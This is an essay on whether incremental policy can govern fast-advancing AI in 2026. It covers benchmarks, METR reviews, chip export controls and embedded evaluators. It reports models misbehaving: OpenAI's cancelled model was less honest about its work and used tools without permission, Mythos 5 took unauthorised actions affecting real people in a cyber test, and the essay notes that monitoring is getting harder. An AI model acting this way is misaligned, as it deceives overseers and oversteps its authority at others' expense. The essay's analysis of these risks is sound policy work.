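Suppose patients wait 20 weeks for an operation, and a hospital shortens the wait by 4 weeks each year. Most patients might say the hospital has done too little. Small changes are still enough if patients would accept an 8-week wait in three years, but not if the hospital had to reach 8 weeks within a year.

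Small steps that nobody has taken are also hard to judge. Congress has not given CAISI the modest sum that Watney thinks it needs, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Problems that persist in the meantime do not show that these steps are too small. Dror could reply that a government's failure to take cheap and popular measures is exactly the inertia he described. That is a good reason to find out what is blocking the measures, but a government that cannot manage the cheap ones may not manage a radical reform either.

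The polls and the Delphi study therefore count against complacency more than against incrementalism. They show that many people want better policy. Judging whether small changes could provide it quickly enough requires looking at what AI has done and why it has not done worse.

### The case that present policy is working

A defender of present policy can reasonably argue that its results are good enough to build on. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and each law added something. A leading company has cancelled a valuable product after its own safety tests. No AI catastrophe has occurred, although hundreds of millions of people use the technology. Lindblom never expected successful policymaking to look tidy, and he would not have expected the federal government to get its first emergency restriction right.

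AI laws have accumulated faster than many observers of American politics would have predicted. This is progress, but the number of laws passed doesn't measure their results. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, and its effect depends on whether regulators have the staff to check what companies publish. Experts in the Delphi study considered such staff the most important resource.

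The cancelled product was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

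This is good evidence that internal tests can find a serious problem and that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of one. It is much weaker evidence about public policy, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and neither report mentions a legal requirement. Laws such as California's may have helped indirectly, since a company that has published a safety framework has more to lose by ignoring it. Zeff called the decision a rare case, and a single cancellation cannot show how often a company releases a model that its tests should have stopped.

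The absence of a catastrophe is the most important of these facts, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10 per cent a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there would still have been a 66 per cent chance of getting through the first four years without one. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 96 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one, but only by about three to two. Even those odds overstate the evidence for safety today, because the models of the first few years were much less capable than those of 2026.

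Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points to Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months it overlooked a gap in one of its filters meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, anyone who judged the filter by the lack of a disaster would have concluded that it was working.

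There have been warning signs too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test of hacking skills. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, with its usual cyber safeguards off, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use. AI-assisted cyberattacks also rose in the autumn, CyberScoop reported in November.

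### Why the risk is low

The most useful evidence about outcomes comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had by July. In one part, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. METR's staff published a review of that part in October.

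Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

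Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review covers only one company, so other developers' models could be safer or more dangerous.

A second review, for which METR had far more access to the company's data, supports the same conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's position depended on models staying below certain levels of ability, and it was no longer clear that they had.

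The trend in Anthropic's risk ratings is also less reassuring than the ratings themselves. In 2025 Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by two earlier models as very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because those models' abilities were limited. By August 2026, according to the security blog, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The change is small, but if policy were improving, the rating should fall, or at least hold steady as models become stronger.

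Two companies can have the same level of risk today for very different reasons. In the invented example below, a disaster happens only if a model is able to cause it, attempts it, and gets past the company's safeguards.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the model is able to cause the disaster** | 1% | 50% |
| **Chance that it attempts to, if able** | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance that the safeguards fail, if it does** | 20% | 0.4% |
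| **Risk now** | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| **Risk once a model is certainly able** | 2% | 0.04% |

A regulator who looked only at present risk would treat the companies alike. But when each builds a model that is certainly able to cause the disaster, the risk doubles at Company B and rises a hundredfold at Company A. This assumes, favorably to both companies, that a more capable model is no better at evading safeguards. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic in mid-2026 was more like Company A.

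Present results are a weak base for small policy changes. Lindblom's official adjusts a policy that has worked tolerably well and relies on the record of earlier adjustments. If the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, that record is little evidence of whether the policy would have prevented one. It may even mislead, because years without disaster would have followed a useless rule as well as an excellent one. Developers are also working hard to remove the limits on the models' abilities that have kept the risk low. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own argument is that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

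Small steps could still be enough if they strengthen the safeguards as quickly as the models improve. To keep its risk at 0.02 per cent, Company A would have to reduce the failure rate of its safeguards from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent before the stronger model arrives. If it cut the rate by a fifth every month, which would be impressive progress, it would need 21 months. That pace would be acceptable if the stronger model took at least that long to arrive. If the model arrived after six months, the safeguards would still fail about 5 per cent of the time, and the risk would be 26 times what it is now.

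## Does the problem stay the same while AI capabilities grow?

The faster a developer's models improve, the less time it has to strengthen its safeguards. But Dror's condition about the continuity of problems concerns more than speed. A problem can grow quickly without changing in nature, and even slow, steady growth can reach a point where the old remedy no longer applies.

### Rate, direction and kind

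A problem has continuity of rate if it grows at a pace officials can extrapolate from the past. It has continuity of direction if it keeps growing in the same areas, so officials know where to look for the next difficulty. It has continuity of kind if the same sort of people or systems cause the same sort of harm in the same way, so earlier remedies are still relevant.

A problem can change in kind while its rate and direction of change stay the same. If a river rises 10 centimetres a day, a town can keep the water out by adding a row of sandbags every morning. On the day the water reaches the electricity substation, the river has risen by the usual 10 centimetres, but the town now has to run its hospital without power. Dror's example of the New Deal suggests that he was thinking mainly of changes in kind. Rate and direction also matter to incrementalists, because they use the last step to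 judge how large the next one should be and what direction it should take.

AI benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do, have the same weakness as the river gauge. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any one goes wrong.

| Model's success on each step | Attacks it completes without help |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a benchmark of single steps, the model's score would rise modestly, from 90 to 99 per cent. At 90 per cent, an attacker needs a skilled person to fix most attempts, so the police can concentrate on skilled criminals. At 99 per cent, almost anyone with access to the model can carry out the attack. The example assumes that the steps fail independently and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. Real models correct some of them, so attackers would stop needing skilled help at a lower score.

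Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring, which gave credit only for entirely correct answers. With partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

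That dispute is now mostly over, but both sides had a point that matters for policy. Forecasters who give partial credit have a better chance of seeing a change coming. But all-or-nothing scoring is right for measuring harm to victims, because an attack that almost works does no damage.

### How fast models have improved

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work using software tools, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in results that Anthropic published on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

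The best score therefore rose more than 16-fold in about 13 months. It cannot do so again, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Over the same period, the failure rate fell by about two fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent. The index shows that agents have improved enormously, but it is a poor guide to whether the pace is steady, because the size of the change depends on whether one counts successes or failures.

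METR's measure, the time horizon, has no such ceiling. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human times. A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours if, according to the curve, it has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person does.

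*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents a new version of the measure that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8-fold if it doubles every four.

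The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

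A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases. If the horizon doubled at the same pace through both ranges, AI ability must have grown faster in the later one.

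### What forecasters expected

Officials who extrapolated from the older trend would have expected too little progress, as most forecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting political events) and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

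Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

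Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts a technology much more slowly than laboratories develop it. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of extremely rapid progress.

Todd attributes many of his misses to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last. That one mistake would lead a forecaster to underestimate a mathematics test, a programming test and a time horizon all at once, so a long list of misses is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks. The list still shows how badly a policy based on the same assumption would have done.

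Underestimating progress is a particular problem for incrementalists because they fit each step to what they expect next. Suppose officials prepare safeguards for the tasks that models will be able to do in a year. They assume that the length of these tasks doubles every seven months, so they prepare for a 3.3-fold increase, but it actually doubles every four months and increases 8-fold. Their safeguards then cover tasks less than half as long as the ones models can do. A planner who made the same forecast but prepared for a 10-fold increase, to be safe, would still be covered, but would have paid for unneeded safeguards if progress had slowed.

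The incrementalists can reduce the error by reviewing their policy every four months. They would then expect task length to grow 1.5-fold and find that it had doubled, which is a much smaller shortfall. But they also have to correct the forecast, because if they treat each shortfall as bad luck and keep assuming that task length doubles every seven months, they will fall short at every review. Lindblom's method copes well when some steps turn out too large and others too small. In Todd's record, nearly all the large errors on capabilities are in the same direction.

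People do learn from such errors, though not always quickly enough. Todd reports that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that was still too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, having already raised her estimate in case the faster trend continued. By early March the best model was at about 12 hours, up from about five, though the measurement was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours). She now considered her forecast much too conservative.

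Governments also get evidence of harm later than the models arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm. According to the report, AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically.

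Legislation makes the mismatch worse, because models improve within months and laws often take years. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it will grow at least 16-fold between the adoption of Illinois's audit requirement and the first audits. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that rules written once soon stop matching practice. He wants public institutions to review their rules every three or six months, and to agree beforehand which new capabilities or incidents would trigger stricter controls. He has not tested the proposal, but at that doubling rate, an agency that followed it would see at most two doublings between reviews.

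The rate of growth has therefore not been continuous in the sense that matters most to a legislature. AI capabilities have kept growing roughly exponentially, but the exponential growth rate has changed, and most experts did not foresee by how much. An agency that can revise its rules every few months may still keep up if it also revises its forecasts.

### Where the improvement comes

The direction of progress has been easier to predict. Models have improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Newsroom America links this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can use it on a very large scale when software can check the results. It is much harder to use for tasks like choosing a new line of research, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

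In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar weakness in six recent models that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

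In a stronger criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

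If Naam is right, officials who treat benchmark horizons as a description of ordinary work will expect disruption far too soon. METR warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge. Its human completion times are also based on people new to a project, such as freelance contractors, and experienced employees would often be quicker. But slow progress on messy office work is little reassurance about hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

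Given this pattern, officials have good reason to expect new difficulties in software, cybersecurity and mathematics before management or diplomacy, and can look there first. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, from different starting points, so lagging fields may follow later. The pattern would also change if developers found a good way to train models on matters of judgement. Continuity of direction has held so far, and incrementalists can rely on it more than on any other part of Dror's condition.

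### Faster attacks and a broken signature scheme

The best evidence that the problem stays the same in kind comes from cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

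Lindblom would have hoped for this. Officials already know which practices work, and they can press more organisations to adopt them. However, the finding covers only attacks that the agency noticed, and novel attacks are more likely to go unnoticed than familiar ones. Stopping "nearly all" attacks also becomes less reassuring as their number grows. If good practice stops 98 of every 100 attacks, a tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 raises the number that get through from two to 20.

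A remedy can fail against a familiar kind of attack if the attack becomes faster. An organisation that installs security updates within two weeks is safe from attackers who need a month to exploit a newly published flaw, but not from attackers who need a day. The organisation can respond by installing updates sooner, which is a change of degree, until no human team can work fast enough.

The case of HAWK is less reassuring. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. It was meant to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, as Anthropic reported on 28 July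 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so a key that falls from 128 bits to 64 becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break. Better security practice would not have helped users of HAWK, because the weakness was in the mathematics.

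Human cryptographers have found similar flaws before. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption that had survived years of review. The withdrawal of HAWK also did the public little harm, because nobody had deployed it. Standards agencies review candidates for years to find such flaws early.

Expert review is weaker evidence of security than it was before 2026, when two years without a successful attack was a good reason to trust a scheme. One researcher with an AI model can now find in days what the reviewers missed. A standards agency could respond with a fairly small step, using AI to search every candidate for attacks before approving it. It has no equally simple remedy for schemes already in use around the world.

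### AI that does AI research

The most likely change in the nature of the problem is that AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements of this, but they measured different things.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models judged who had led each piece of work. Hong found that models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a model may also give too much credit to another copy of itself. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work, which is weak evidence of its share of the progress. If Claude leads many routine experiments while people choose the few that matter, its contribution to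 progress is smaller than 26 per cent.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

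These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Suppose they hand over 100 tasks and the agents complete 46. If the researchers then learn to keep back 20 tasks on which the agents always fail, the success rate rises to 46 out of 80, or 58 per cent, even though the model hasn't improved. The figures can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder work. And results on tasks of a few hours don't show whether an agent could run a project lasting months.

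Faster work on such tasks does not necessarily speed up research as a whole. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI reduces that time to nothing, the researcher can complete at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. Staff opinions are not a reliable guide either. METR (2026) judged in May that a survey Anthropic cited about its employees' use of AI was weak evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

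The most direct evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

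Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in ability, followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An official who relies on public benchmarks may therefore see continuity for months after it has ended inside the laboratories.

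Doubling the speed of research would make the same problem move faster, but the problem itself would change if people no longer directed the work. Regulators now learn about a model largely from the people who built it, and those people may be unable to explain decisions that an earlier model made. Dangerous behaviour could also appear during research, before release, when rules about public products would not apply. Each new model might then speed up work on the next, making experience from one interval between models a poor guide to the following one.

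The evidence from Anthropic meets only part of Makrehchi's test of self-improvement without human oversight. AI's contribution seems to have become material, but humans still oversee the work, at least formally, since the 26 per cent refers to supervised work. Another of his tests is whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it, but nobody yet has good enough data to apply that test.

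Officials therefore have to judge, one policy area at a time, whether the problem has changed in kind. Employment policy and most ordinary cybersecurity still face familiar problems. Cryptographic standards face a partly new one, since agencies can no longer trust a scheme merely because human experts have failed to break it. In AI research, the change is well under way but incomplete. An incrementalist government could begin there by requiring developers to report, by a common method, how much of their research AI leads. Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's 46 per cent cannot be compared, and officials cannot tell from either figure how close any company is to doing research without people.

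## Do the tools for governing AI stay usable?

A rule that developers must report how much of their research is led by AI would help only if officials could check the reports and act on them. Dror's third condition, the continuity of means, concerns this ability. It can fail because an old instrument stops working, or because a new one makes a policy possible that officials had rightly ruled out. Most of Dror's examples are of new instruments, such as weapons and teaching machines.

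### Counting the computation used in training

Several laws sort AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers and report incidents. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure.

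*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains why this measure is attractive. Larger training runs have produced better models fairly predictably, computation is easy to count and hard to hide, and only a few manufacturers make the necessary chips. The developer also knows the figure before release, when nobody outside the company has seen what the model can do.

But the count leaves out the computation that a model performs when people use it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a short piece of text) that the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Using the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes or writes. If it reasons through a million tokens before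 answering, instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much computation and may solve much harder problems, with no change in its training compute.

Developers now rely heavily on this technique, called inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, although larger training runs still helped too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference-time scaling could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The paper adds that many techniques reached a plateau beyond which more computation did not help, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much computation might waste most of it. Researchers can raise such plateaus, but that takes time and skill.

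*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them imposes obligations based on the computation used when a model is run. It also lists other ways to build a strong model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. It still describes thresholds as useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

Raising or lowering the threshold would not restore the old connection between training compute and ability. Lowering it would catch more of the small models that become powerful in use, but also many harmless ones, while raising it would spare harmless models but miss more of the dangerous ones. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second tier instead, perhaps at 10²⁴ operations, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This is still a fairly small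 change, but officials would have to judge how a developer trained a model as well as how much compute the training used.

Computation at the time of use is hard to count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several organisations can share the work, and that one agent can save results for another to use later, so it may be unclear where a single run begins and ends. Some agents also learn while they work, which makes it harder to separate training from use.

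OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely options, and better models have lower scores. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would be useful but less effective than other ways of slowing development, partly because companies could manipulate the score. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have a high perplexity on ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledged that the measure misses progress after the first stage of training, so it has much the same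 gap as training compute.

### Renting the chips that China cannot buy

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the first rule had serious gaps. Officials underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too much on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale.

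BIS revised the rule a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) commented that export controls "will remain a moving target" and had to be one because the technology was changing so fast. That reasoning fits Lindblom's case for incremental policymaking.

The revision did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a company could legally rent Nvidia chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia, because BIS had built its powers around the movement of physical goods. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years, providing computing power through the cloud had not counted as an export.

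Officials had plenty of warning about remote access to chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, an analysis of the October 2023 revision, mentioned that the Chinese company iFlyTek had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 but which still needed the Senate's approval. The Commerce Department also shelved draft rules, including one to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models, and within weeks BIS began reviewing remote access.

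The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that chips sold there would be diverted to China.

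The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. At 40 per cent of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, they would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese developer therefore could not train a very large model in a reasonable time at one data centre below the limit. Networked data centres that work as a unit count together, so a developer could avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites only if the authorities did not discover the connection.

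Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on operators who want more American chips, but operators who already have all the chips they need have less reason to comply.

There are signs that the rule matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost all overseas computing power. The rule could also further delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. That model was already late, partly because of American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.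 Z.AI has also released a smaller model with a new design, which Z.AI says performs like models about three or four times the size. If that is right, developers will respond to scarce chips partly by building models that need fewer of them.

### Repairs that arrive late

The history of chip controls offers some support to each side. BIS has repeatedly found gaps and closed them without a comprehensive plan. The one attempt at a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, lasted four months before the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022, with a clear long-term direction.

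But the remote-access repair came about three years after CSIS had described the gap. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly companies find the next gap. Suppose they find one six months after each repair. If officials take three years to respond, the controls work for 6 of every 42 months, or 14 per cent of the time. If officials take three months, the controls work for 6 of every 9 months, or 67 per cent. The repairs are the same size in both cases, which supports Lindblom's argument for quick, small steps.

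BIS could probably have been much faster. The rule took effect about four months after Kimi K3 appeared, so most of the three years went by before the government made a determined attempt. Doubts about BIS's legal authority and disagreement within the administration over how strict to be explain some of the delay. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This fits Dror's view that the pressure to change often has to come from outside, though one announcement is not enough to establish why an agency was slow.

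Companies can also use the time before a repair. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese developers rushed to reserve overseas capacity in early November because they feared new restrictions. Nvidia itself had already begun to limit overseas rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market. The price suggests that physical controls make the chips scarce, though it also shows that some get through.

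A late repair to chip controls is still worth making because each new generation of models needs more computing power. The repair cannot undo Kimi K3 or what Moonshot's staff learned from building it, but it can slow the development of later models. Even so, the delay loses much of the benefit, and late repair would work less well against a danger that a single model could cause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

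Developers and governments also rely on monitoring what models do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting harder with frontier models.

But independent evaluators have gained much better access to the companies. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

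The comparison with banks overstates the power of AI evaluators. Bank examiners work for public authorities that have a legal right to inspect a bank and can order it to change its practices. AI evaluators have access because the companies invited them. They can publish a warning, but they cannot stop a training run. A developer that refuses to admit evaluators may be the one that most needs inspection.

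Even so, this is the kind of new means Dror had in mind, because it makes new policies practical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators at all frontier AI companies. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. A government could not enforce the waiting period by examining products on sale, because the regulated activity takes place inside the company. Someone with access to the company's computing records and staff would have a much better chance of enforcing it.

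In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create those tools.

### AI as an inspector

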